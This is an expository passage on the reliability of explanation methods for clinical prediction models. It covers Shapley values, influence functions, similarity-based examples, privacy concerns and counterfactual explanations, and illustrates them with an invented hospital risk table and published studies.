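Another criticism is that Shapley values can misrank features when relevance is defined by logical rules. Under this definition, a set of the patient's values is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever the other values are. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any value were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a non-zero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one in models with any number of yes/no features.

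The risk table contains a mild example. A second patient is over 75 and has high lactate but breathes normally. The risk is 46, so no alert fires. The alert never fires for patients with a normal respiratory rate, so that feature is sufficient by itself to prevent it, and age and lactate are irrelevant. If we score the alert instead of the risk, counting 100 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't, the average is 37.5 for a reference group in which each feature is present in half the patients, independently of the others. Respiratory rate then gets −45.8 points, and age and lactate get +4.2 each.

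The 4.2 is defensible, because someone who didn't know the respiratory rate would be right to think an alert more likely after learning that the patient is over 75. Shapley values average over such states of partial knowledge and sufficient sets don't, so the two approaches define importance differently. The ranking in this example is still sensible. A ranking with an irrelevant feature at the top would send a doctor to the wrong part of the chart. The proofs show that some models produce such rankings, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the question of how common those models are to future research.

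### Reading a score as the effect of a change

A doctor who sees a score of +20 for lactate may conclude that a lower lactate would have meant a lower predicted risk. Three invented models that use nothing but lactate (in mmol/L) show that this doesn't follow:

| Model | Risk at 1 (reference) | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 (patient) | Risk at 5 | Lactate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 23 | 30 | 37 | +20 |
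| Second | 10 | 37 | 30 | 23 | +20 |
| Third | 50 | 23 | 30 | 37 | −20 |

With only one feature, the score must equal the patient's risk minus the reference risk, because scores are additive. The first and second models therefore get the same score, although lowering the lactate from 4 to 3 reduces the risk by 7 points in the first and raises it by 7 in the second. The third model predicts the same risk as the first at all lactate values near the patient's but gets the opposite score, because the two models differ at the reference.

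Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features, for any method that satisfies additivity (which they call completeness) and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Their theorem treats the scores as a diagnostic test. Suppose a doctor adopts some rule for deciding, from the scores, whether raising a feature would raise or lower the prediction. The rule's sensitivity is the rate of right answers it can guarantee for every model of one kind, and its specificity is the rate it can guarantee for every model of the other kind. For any such rule,

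specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A rule for reading the scores that guarantees 80% accuracy when a model's prediction rises as a feature increases can guarantee no more than 20% when the prediction falls. A doctor could match those guarantees by ignoring the scores and answering "rising" at random 80% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the patient's value and that part of the reference group lies outside that range. The researchers say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values. The theorem also assumes that the set of models training could have produced includes functions made of a few straight pieces, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. It doesn't cover linear models, which the usual methods explain correctly.

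Because this worst case may never arise in models trained on real data, Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple one-feature curves, they proved that the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the curve at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, none from patient care. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded how the prediction responded, and checked whether the response could have been predicted from the scores. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables.

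SHAP scores divide up the difference between two predictions and were never meant to forecast the effect of a change. The theorem doesn't invalidate that division, but people do read the scores as forecasts. Bilodeau's team cite a study of cancer trials in which the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival result.

If a clinician wants to know what the model would predict for a different lactate, the software can simply run the model again with that lactate. Bilodeau's team work out how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. If a response means a change of at least ε in the output, δ is the range of values to try, and the output changes at most L times as fast as the feature, then n random tries detect a response with probability at least

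1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. For a 1% change in output, a 5% range and L = 1, five runs detect it at least 92% of the time. The cost grows quickly when several features change together: for ten features the researchers put it at roughly 20,000 runs. Checking a single blood result is easily affordable.

### What one explanation reveals about a complex model

A doctor may also hope to learn how the model treats patients like this one. Günther and colleagues study how much can be learned about a model from a single explanation. Suppose the doctor knows only that the model is a decision tree and that it returned 58. A huge number of trees would return 58, and the feature-importance scores rule out those that would have given different scores. They call the explanation informative if the remaining trees are less flexible as a group than the full set that would return 58.

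They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of models can fit pure noise. Draw n random patients x₁ to xₙ, give each a label σ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model f in the set that best matches the labels. The complexity is the average, over many draws, of that model's value of

(1/n) × [ σ₁f(x₁) + σ₂f(x₂) + … + σₙf(xₙ) ]

If the scores leave this number unchanged, the remaining models can fit arbitrary labels as well as before, so the doctor has learned nothing substantial about predictions for other patients.

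SHAP with marginal averaging is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative for trees with a fixed maximum depth. The software computes the scores by mixing the patient's values with other people's, so every case it uses shares at least one exact value with the patient. Few other patients share an exact value, such as a lactate of 4.17, so a deep enough tree can treat those few separately from everyone else. The scores then show nothing about the tree's predictions for everyone else except their average risk. SHAP is also uninformative for models that add up one deep tree per feature, even though exact SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution in such models. Gradients are likewise uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, but informative if the gradient is limited in size and can't change quickly.

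Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for high-risk uses unless the developer also vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable. The mathematics alone does not support so strong a conclusion. Scores can be uninformative in their sense and still divide this patient's 58 correctly among the features. The result also classifies explanations only as informative or not, without measuring how much they reveal, as the researchers acknowledge, and models in real use lie somewhere between a shallow tree and one of unlimited depth. Still, the result means that a doctor who sees a high score for lactate cannot be sure from the scores that the model would also weigh lactate heavily in the next similar patient.

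The remedy is to supply more information with the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gradient becomes informative, even for models whose gradients may change abruptly, if it comes with a guarantee that it changes only slowly within some region around the patient. The paper proposes printing such guarantees beside each explanation. It also cites studies showing that whoever builds a model can manipulate its explanations.

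### Tests of heat maps

Researchers began testing saliency maps before most of this theory existed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Some sharper maps, including the detailed version of Grad-CAM, hardly changed, which suggests that they were mostly showing edges in the picture. A map that passes this test meets only the minimal requirement of depending on the network.

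In 2022 Adriel Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven matched the outlines less well than other radiologists did, especially for small or irregular abnormalities. When a map and an outline disagree, the map may misrepresent the network, or the network may be using something outside the abnormality, like the pneumonia detector that relied on hospital artifacts. Comparison with outlines can't separate these two causes, so it measures plausibility as well as faithfulness. In either case, a radiologist shouldn't use the highlighted area to locate the disease.

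The image experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because they compare the scores with the network's responses. On handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs, every method they tried did about as well as guessing, including the simple gradients that had done well on tabular data. However, they tested single pixels, not the whole regions a doctor looks at when reading a heat map.

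A method can also do well on average and fail for particular patients. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, studied networks that classify signals recorded over time, a task they compare to finding heart disease in an electrocardiogram. They corrupted the parts of each signal that an explanation had marked as most important and measured how far the network's output fell. On an artificial dataset, they corrupted the 15% of points that DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, ranked highest. The average fall was a respectable 0.66 on their normalized scale, but in two of the four signals they display, the output barely moved. In those two, the marked points were scattered over the whole signal instead of clustering on the burst that distinguished the classes.

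A small fall doesn't always mean a bad explanation, because some cases lie so far from the decision threshold that corruption hardly affects them. Wei and colleagues ran additional tests of this effect. They mainly recommend reporting the whole spread of results across cases, since a clinician relies on the explanation for one patient.

### Tests against a known answer

The most direct test of feature-importance scores is to compute them for a model whose true importances are already available. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) does this with a glass-box model that predicts whether a person has ever had a heart attack, built from 442,067 people's answers to a US health survey. The model adds up a learned curve for each feature and some extra terms for pairs of features, so the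 researchers could read its importances directly and compare them with the estimates from SHAP and LIME.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Method | Model explained | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order (if no ties) |
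|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | The glass-box model | 0.724 | 86% |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | The glass-box model | 0.870 | 94% |
| LIME, any number of samples | The glass-box model | about 0.626 | 81% |
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | A different model made of trees | 0.884 | 94% |

KernelSHAP recovered most of the ranking once it had enough samples, but LIME did not improve with more samples. LIME's overlap with the true top ten had a Jaccard index of 0.45 (the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either), so it found about six of the ten. LIME may have been at some disadvantage because the researchers gave it categories such as smoking status coded as whole numbers. The TreeSHAP figure is harder to interpret because the researchers used TreeSHAP on a different model, for which the true ranking may be different.

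These importances are global, so errors in individual explanations can cancel out in the ranking for the whole survey population. A tau of 0.870 is therefore an encouraging sign that KernelSHAP is a good guide to the model in general, but it doesn't measure how often KernelSHAP picks the right top feature for individual patients.

Planting a rule in the model's instructions gives a known answer against which importance scores for a single case can be checked. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, planted simple logical rules in 86 test cases for language models that classify text. Under an "or" rule, either of two triggers is enough, so adding the second barely changes the probability. KernelSHAP recovered the interaction between the two triggers in 57% to 82% of these cases, depending on the model, when it worked with probabilities, and in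 89% to 100% when it worked with log-odds. This is a small preprint about text classifiers, so the percentages may not carry over to hospital data. The same problem could easily arise there, since two signs of severe illness may each be enough to push a predicted risk close to 100%.

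## How does sample importance trace a prediction to past patients, and how reliable is it?

Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* that feature-importance scores don't explain why the model relies on the features they rank. The reason lies in the training records, so sample importance traces the prediction to the past patients in them. Software could list either the most similar patients or the most influential ones as "relevant cases", and a clinician who confuses the two will misread the list.

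### Finding patients who resemble this one

The simplest similarity method is nearest neighbours, which measures the distance from the current patient to every past patient and shows the closest few. Which patients are closest depends on how the software measures distance. Suppose the current patient is 80 years old with a lactate of 4 mmol/L. One past patient was 78 with a lactate of 2, and another was 70 with a lactate of 4. If age is measured in years, the 78-year-old is closer (a distance of 2.8 against 10). If age is measured in decades, the 70-year-old is closer (1.0 against 2.0), even though the patients and the model are the same.

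Software can avoid this choice of units by measuring distance inside a neural network. Each layer turns the patient's data into a list of numbers called the patient's latent representation. Two patients with nearly the same representation in the last layer before the output get nearly the same prediction, even if their charts look different.

Crabbé's team built a method called SimplEx on this idea. The user chooses a set of known patients, called the corpus, and the software looks for a weighted mixture of them that comes as close as possible to the current patient's representation h:

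minimize the distance between h and w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_C h_C

No weight may be negative, and the weights must sum to 1. If the network's last step is linear, applying the same weights to the corpus patients' predictions also reconstructs the new patient's prediction. For example, the patient's 58 might be a mixture of three known patients with predictions of 70, 50 and 40 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because 35 + 15 + 8 = 58. In a network that outputs probabilities, this works for the score before it is converted into a probability. SimplEx also divides each corpus patient's contribution among that patient's features, using a version of integrated gradients.

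The residual is the distance between this patient and the best mixture, measured in the network's internal representation. A large residual means that no combination of known patients closely matches this one there, so the model may be extrapolating.

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a network that predicts death from prostate cancer, using data on 240,486 patients from a US cancer registry. Mixtures of about five patients from a corpus of only 100 reproduced the network's representations and outputs almost perfectly. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and adding more neighbours made them worse because the extra ones were irrelevant.

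They then imagined using the US model in Britain. The British patients in their data were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease than the American ones. They mixed 100 patients from each country and sorted them by residual against an American corpus. This identified the British patients more reliably than the competing methods did, though some American patients were too similar to the British ones to separate.

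One British patient in the study, whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, shows how much the choice of corpus matters. In a corpus of 1,000 Americans, he matched patients with very similar features and correct predictions, so an American doctor would have seen no reason to doubt his prediction. In a corpus of 1,000 British patients, his most relevant match was someone whose outcome the model had also predicted wrongly. The researchers argue that the British corpus is the relevant one for a British patient. They illustrate the check with two patients, too few to show how often it would catch an error or raise a false alarm.

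ProtoDash, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), picks a few patients, or prototypes, to represent a whole group. It begins with the candidate who is most similar on average to the group and gives that candidate a weight. It then scores every other candidate by

average similarity to the group − weighted similarity to the prototypes already chosen

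and adds the one with the highest score, recalculates the weights and repeats. Suppose candidates P, Q and R have average similarities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40 to the group. P comes first, with a weight of 0.60. If Q's similarity to P is 0.9 and R's is 0.1, Q now scores 0.55 − 0.54 = 0.01 and R scores 0.40 − 0.06 = 0.34. The software picks R, because Q would add almost nothing to P.

Chari, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Clinical Context for User-Centered Explainability*, used ProtoDash with a model that predicts chronic kidney disease within a year of a type 2 diabetes diagnosis. ProtoDash selected 20 representative high-risk patients, so a primary-care doctor could see the range of patients the model flags without reading every record. These examples help in judging the model, but they are closer to a global explanation than to an explanation of one patient's risk.

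In 2019 Narayan Hegde and colleagues at Google described SMILY, a tool that searches stored tissue slides for regions that resemble one a pathologist selects. Its network was trained on everyday photographs, such as pictures of dogs and trees, without any diagnoses. The retrieved slides may help a pathologist make a diagnosis, but they don't explain the prediction of a model that wasn't used to choose them.

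Lenhof and colleagues note that a set of similar patients doesn't by itself explain a prediction, even when the right model is used to select them. The hope is that a reader who knows those patients will recognize what they have in common.

### Removing one patient at a time

Influence methods are used to find which past patients a prediction depends on. Leave-one-out retraining does this exactly, by deleting one patient, training the model again and comparing the predictions. In the invented hospital, retraining takes a single division because the patient's risk is the share of 12 past patients who deteriorated, which is 58.3% before rounding.

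| Change to the 12 records | Deteriorated / total | Risk (%) | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 / 12 | 58.3 | Yes |
| Remove one who deteriorated | 6 / 11 | 54.5 | Yes |
| Remove one who did not | 7 / 11 | 63.6 | Yes |
| Remove two who deteriorated | 5 / 10 | 50.0 | Yes |
| Remove three who deteriorated | 4 / 9 | 44.4 | No |
| Relabel one as not deteriorated | 6 / 12 | 50.0 | Yes |
| Relabel two as not deteriorated | 5 / 12 | 41.7 | No |

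Each patient who deteriorated raises the predicted risk by 3.8 points, and each patient who didn't lowers it by 5.3. Patients who didn't deteriorate each have more influence because a prediction of 58 is further from their outcome of 0 than from the other group's outcome of 100.

Removing three patients who deteriorated, or relabelling two, would cancel the alert. This would show a doctor that the alert depends on very few people. If a clerk had entered the wrong outcome for two of the seven, there should have been no alert. The doctor could not have learned this from any of the feature-importance scores for this patient.

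However, these influences can't be read as shares of the 58, because seven patients at +3.8 and five at −5.3 add up to zero, apart from rounding. Crabbé and colleagues similarly criticize influence scores in general because it isn't clear how to rebuild a prediction from them.

### Influence functions

A hospital with 20,000 training patients would have to train its model 20,000 more times to find every patient's influence exactly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought in a shortcut from statistics. They work out how the model's weights would respond if one training patient counted very slightly less, and then extend that response in a straight line until the patient counts for nothing. For n training patients, the predicted risk f changes by about

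change in f from removing patient z ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on patient z, which measures how that loss changes with each weight. ∇f measures how the current patient's predicted risk changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how steeply the average loss over all training patients rises as the weights move from their best values. Removing one patient has little effect where this loss rises steeply, because data from many other patients constrain the weights, but it can have a large effect where the loss is flat.

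The model for the 12 patients has only one weight, the risk θ. If the loss is (θ − y)², with y equal to 1 for deterioration and 0 otherwise, then ∇L(z) = 2(θ − y), H = 2 and ∇f = 1. Removing a patient who deteriorated should therefore change the risk by (0.583 − 1)/12, or −3.5 points, compared with a true change of −3.8. For a patient who didn't deteriorate, the formula gives +4.9, compared with a true change of +5.3. If the row held 120 patients in the same proportions, removing one who deteriorated would lower the risk by only about 0.35 points.

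The straight-line estimate becomes less accurate when several patients are removed at once. When three who deteriorated are removed, the formula predicts a risk of 47.9%, but the retrained model gives 44.4%. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) addresses this by adding a second-order term to account for the curve. In this example, such a term changes the estimate to 45.3%.

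Koh and Liang measured the effect on the loss for a test case, which requires knowing its outcome. When a patient's outcome is not yet known, software can instead measure the effect on the predicted risk, as above, or on the model's confidence in its own answer. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses confidence. A training example has a positive score if removing it would lower the model's confidence, and a negative score if removing it would raise it.

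The Hessian also requires the most computation. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang avoid building it by iteratively approximating the product of H⁻¹ and the test case's gradient, once per test case, and then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient.

They checked their estimates by retraining the models. For logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. A small neural network with 2,616 weights was a harder test because its training had not fully converged, but the correlation for the 100 most influential images was still 0.86.

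### Why a similar patient may have no influence

In the risk table, a past patient's similarity to the current patient does not determine their effect on the prediction. Suppose the current patient is 76. A 74-year-old from last year with the same lactate and respiratory rate would rank among the most similar patients, but belongs to the row for younger patients and so has no influence on the predicted risk of 58%. The 12 patients in the bottom row are equally similar to the current patient on all three features, yet seven of them raise the risk and five lower it.

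Koh and Liang show that in logistic regression, a training example's influence is a product of several quantities. These include a Hessian-adjusted measure of its similarity to the test case and the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome for that example. A patient therefore counts for more when the model gave their actual outcome a low probability. An elderly patient who recovered despite a low predicted chance of doing so may influence a prediction more than a dozen typical patients who closely resemble the current one.

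In their image experiments, they trained two models to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. In the simpler model, a training picture had less influence the more its pixels differed from the test picture's, and very different pictures had almost none. In a large neural network, influence depended much less on this difference, and some of the pictures that most helped it recognize a fish were of dogs. A radiologist who was shown a similarly unrelated image as a relevant case would probably think the software was broken.

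### Gradient tracing and Data Shapley

Gradient tracing avoids the Hessian. In the version that Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020 as TracIn, the developer saves copies of the model during training. At each saved copy, the software multiplies the gradient for the training patient by the gradient for the current case, and it adds up the results:

score = sum over saved copies of [ learning rate × ∇L(training patient) · ∇L(current case) ]

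If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that improved the model's fit to the past patient also improved its fit to the current one. Comparing gradients takes little computation, but each product leaves out how much a change to the model would worsen its fit to the other patients. When Koh and Liang tested their formula on a digit classifier without the Hessian, the term that accounts for this effect, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

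Data Shapley, which Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou introduced in 2019, applies Shapley's average to training patients instead of features. It normally measures how much each patient adds to the model's accuracy on a test set, so the scores reflect a patient's value to the model in general. A developer can also apply the same calculation to one prediction. If the invented model returns 50 when the bottom row is empty, each patient who deteriorated has a Shapley value of +12.1 points, and each patient who didn't has a value of −15.3.

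These scores are much larger than the leave-one-out influences of +3.8 and −5.3, because they include orders in which the patient joins when only one or two others are present. They also add up to the rise from 50 to 58.3, since 7 × 12.1 − 5 × 15.3 is 8.3 apart from rounding. The doctor can see how the prediction divides among the patients, but not directly what would happen if one patient were missing. The scores also take much more computation, because an exact calculation needs a model for every possible subset of the training patients. Twelve patients have 4,096 subsets, so the scores for a real dataset have to be estimated by sampling.

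### Using influence to find faulty data

Koh and Liang give a clinical example of influence at its best. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, training on about 20,000 patients from over 100 US hospitals, with 127 features. Only 24 of these patients were children under ten, of whom 3 had been readmitted. They then removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been readmitted. The model trained on this altered data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set.

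Ranking the training patients by their influence on the prediction for a randomly chosen child whom the model got wrong exposed the problem. The 4 training children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list. The three who had been readmitted pushed the model towards its error, and the fourth pushed it the other way. A developer who saw that list would know that the model had learned about children from four cases. The model's weights did not expose the problem, because 14 of the features had larger weights than the one marking a child.

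Wrong labels are a more common fault. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a person checking the emails one by one. Checking them in order of influence repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the worst-fitting emails or choosing at random.

In 2021, Siyi Tang and colleagues used Data Shapley to score the training images of a pneumonia detector in a large public collection of chest X-rays. Such collections often contain wrong labels because software extracts them from written radiology reports. Removing the lowest-scoring images improved the detector, while removing the highest-scoring ones made it worse. The low-scoring images also included more wrong labels. This is good evidence that training-data scores can help radiologists find records worth rechecking, but it doesn't show that they can explain an individual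 prediction to the patient's doctor.

Influence scores can also expose a security risk. Koh and Liang could make their dog-and-fish network misclassify 57% of the 591 test pictures it had classified correctly, in each case by invisibly altering just one of the 1,800 training pictures. A hospital that finds one record with an outsized influence on many predictions has good reason to check where the record came from.

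### Do the estimates match retraining?

Influence functions assume that the loss is convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets both conditions, but deep networks meet neither.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) measured how much this matters in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For each network, they chose a test image, found the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence, and retrained the network repeatedly, leaving out one of these images each time. They then compared the estimated and actual rankings using Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, is 1 for identical rankings. The networks range from small to large, and the "typical" image is the one with the median loss.

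| Network | Digits, hardest image | Digits, typical image | Photographs, hardest image | Photographs, typical image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The small network resembles the one in Koh and Liang's test, and the estimates for it are good. For ResNet50, the ranking of the top 40 is close to arbitrary. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations fell below 0.15.

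The correlation also depended heavily on weight decay, a training setting that penalizes large weights and that clinicians never see. In a tiny network that classifies flowers, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without.

Small changes in the current patient's data can also change the list of influential past patients. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) points out that these data affect the influence formula only through the gradient for the current case. For a simple network, it shows that a slight change in the input alters this gradient more when there are more inputs. An X-ray with thousands of pixels is therefore more vulnerable than a short table of vital signs.

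### Good answers to a different question

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that the estimates are less fragile than they look. They divided the gap between an influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from a random start can lead to a different solution from the one the network first found, while the estimate stays close to the first.
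2. The software adds a damping term to the Hessian so that it can be inverted, which also discourages the weights from moving far.
3. Developers often stop training early, so retraining changes the network partly by training it for longer.
4. The estimate replaces a curve with a straight line.
5. The software solves the equations only approximately.

The first three accounted for most of the gap in every network they tried. Bae's team regard these as differences between two questions instead of errors. The question that influence functions do answer, in their account, is which weights would minimize

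average change in the predictions for training patients − (1/n) × loss on patient z + (λ/2) × (distance the weights move)²

The middle term pushes the network to fit patient z less well. The other two hold its remaining predictions and its weights nearly still, and λ is the amount of damping. They call the solution the proximal Bregman response function, after the measure of change in the first term. This table gives the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of influence estimates with three versions of the truth, for networks that classify digits:

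| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the existing weights | Proximal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network, two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The researchers removed only 20 random images per network, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the contrast is too large and consistent to be due to chance. A clinician would see a ranked list, and the rankings agreed less well than these correlations suggest. For LeNet, Spearman's correlation with the proximal response was 0.52.

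Bae and colleagues argue convincingly that influence functions compute a well-defined quantity, and that this quantity is enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled records. This is less reassuring for a doctor, because a display that reads "without these three patients, there would have been no alert" is a claim about retraining the model without them, and for a deep network the estimates don't support that claim. An accurate caption would say that these patients influence the prediction most when the rest of the model stays nearly fixed.

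For simpler models, the two questions have nearly the same answer. Bae's team found that the estimates accurately captured the effect of retraining for logistic regression on standard cancer and diabetes datasets. Many clinical risk scores are logistic regression models. A developer can also freeze all but the last layer of a network and treat that layer as a logistic regression, as Koh and Liang did with their classifier of dog and fish images. The influence estimates are then trustworthy for the last layer, but they leave out how training shaped the layers below it.

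### When retraining gives a different answer each time

Comparison with retraining assumes that retraining gives a stable result. Networks usually start from random weights and see the records in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. Basu and colleagues saw large variation in their ImageNet results. When they continued training without removing any images, the loss on one of their two test images fell by 0.679. A change that large can hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

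Suppose repeated training runs on the same hospital records give this patient risks with a standard deviation of 2 points, and removing one past patient lowers the risk by 0.5 points on average. To measure that effect with a standard error of 0.25, a developer would have to train the model 128 times with the past patient and 128 times without. For most patients in a large dataset, the true effect would be far smaller than 0.5, and measuring it would take an impractical number of training runs. Basu's team suggest removing groups of examples instead, because a group has a larger effect. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the reason for the fragility still unclear and re-examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates.

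Most later work no longer treats the original formula as a prediction of retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) lists four earlier papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks, and adopts the proximal question instead. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that the original formula is undefined for such networks because many settings of the weights fit the data, which leaves the Hessian without a suitable inverse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI models work internally, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice, and presents the proximal version as a way to drop the original's unrealistic assumptions.

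Other researchers have tried to address the randomness directly. In 2025 Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom published MAGIC, which holds the random choices of a training run fixed and calculates how the run's outcome depends on each training example. They report nearly optimal estimates of the effect of removing data. That year, Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed estimating how a training example shifts the whole spread of predictions across runs. This estimate seems more useful to a hospital that retrains its model every year, because an influence that holds for only one run will disappear at the next update.

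### Showing one patient's record to explain another's

Even an accurate list of past patients raises a privacy problem, because those people came to the hospital for their own care. Chari and colleagues published feature-importance scores for their 20 diabetes patients only in aggregate because of HIPAA, the US law that protects health records. Aggregate scores can hide differences between patients. In their results, urinary tract stones were the main driver of risk for some patients but not for the group. Chari (2024) also withheld patients' values from the sample answers in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* because of HIPAA.

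Even after names are removed, an unusual combination of age, diagnoses and dates can identify a patient. Influence methods increase this risk because they tend to select patients whose outcomes the model predicted poorly, and such patients are often the easiest to recognize. In 2019 Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick showed that an attacker who repeatedly requests explanations of this type can reconstruct a significant part of the training data, and that minorities and special cases are at greater risk.

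Hiding the outcomes may not help either, because anyone who sees the influence scores may be able to infer them. In the invented hospital, only a patient who deteriorated can have an influence of +3.8, and only one who did not can have an influence of −5.3.

SimplEx partly avoids this problem because its corpus need not come from the training data. A doctor could use patients they have treated, or a hospital could build a corpus from people who have consented. This works only for explanations based on similarity, because influence is measured for patients in the training data, and a hospital that buys a model from a vendor may have no right to see their records. The vendor could supply a summary, such as "7 of 12 comparable patients deteriorated", but the doctor could not check whether those 12 were comparable.

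## How is a counterfactual explanation found?

A counterfactual explanation can describe a patient who never existed, so a hospital can often give one without showing anybody else's record. For the invented patient, whose risk is 58, finding one only requires reading the other seven rows of the risk table:

| Change to the patient's data | Predicted risk (%) | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Normal respiratory rate | 46 | No |
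| Normal lactate | 52 | Yes |
| Age 75 or under | 52 | Yes |
| Normal respiratory rate and lactate | 40 | No |
| Age 75 or under, normal lactate | 22 | No |
| Age 75 or under, normal respiratory rate | 16 | No |
| All three | 10 | No |

Changing the respiratory rate to normal is the only single change that cancels the alert, even though age has the largest Shapley value. Lowering the patient's age leaves the risk at 52, and is impossible in practice.

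If lactate is the only feature that is allowed to change, no counterfactual exists. The software should then report that the alert would fire even if the lactate were normal. Researchers call such a statement a semi-factual explanation.

Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed data. For this reason, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, say that counterfactuals are always truthful about the model, unlike methods such as LIME that approximate it. However, a counterfactual describes only one alternative, and Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, warn that a feature's absence from it doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. For example, "With a normal respiratory rate, the risk would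 be 46" doesn't mention lactate, but without the high lactate the risk would fall further, to 40.

### The search as an optimization problem

A model with dozens of continuous features has no table to read. Wachter and her co-authors therefore search for the changed patient x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the patient's real data, f(x′) is the model's prediction for the changed data x′, and y′ is the target prediction. The squared term penalizes missing the target, the distance d(x, x′) penalizes departing from the real data, and λ sets the balance between the two. The software solves the problem with a small λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the prediction is close enough to the target.

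The search resembles training, except that the model's weights stay fixed while the patient's data change, so the same gradient-based software can do both. The search can settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

For the invented patient, let the target be 49, the highest whole-number risk that doesn't set off the alert, and let d be the number of features changed. The unchanged data give a risk of 58, which misses the target by 9, so the loss is 81λ. A normal respiratory rate gives a risk of 46 and a loss of 9λ + 1, which is lower than 81λ when λ exceeds 1/72. A normal lactate gives the same loss, because its risk of 52 is also 3 points from the target, but 52 still sets off the alert. The software must therefore also check every result against the threshold, because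 the squared penalty is the same for equal misses above and below the target.

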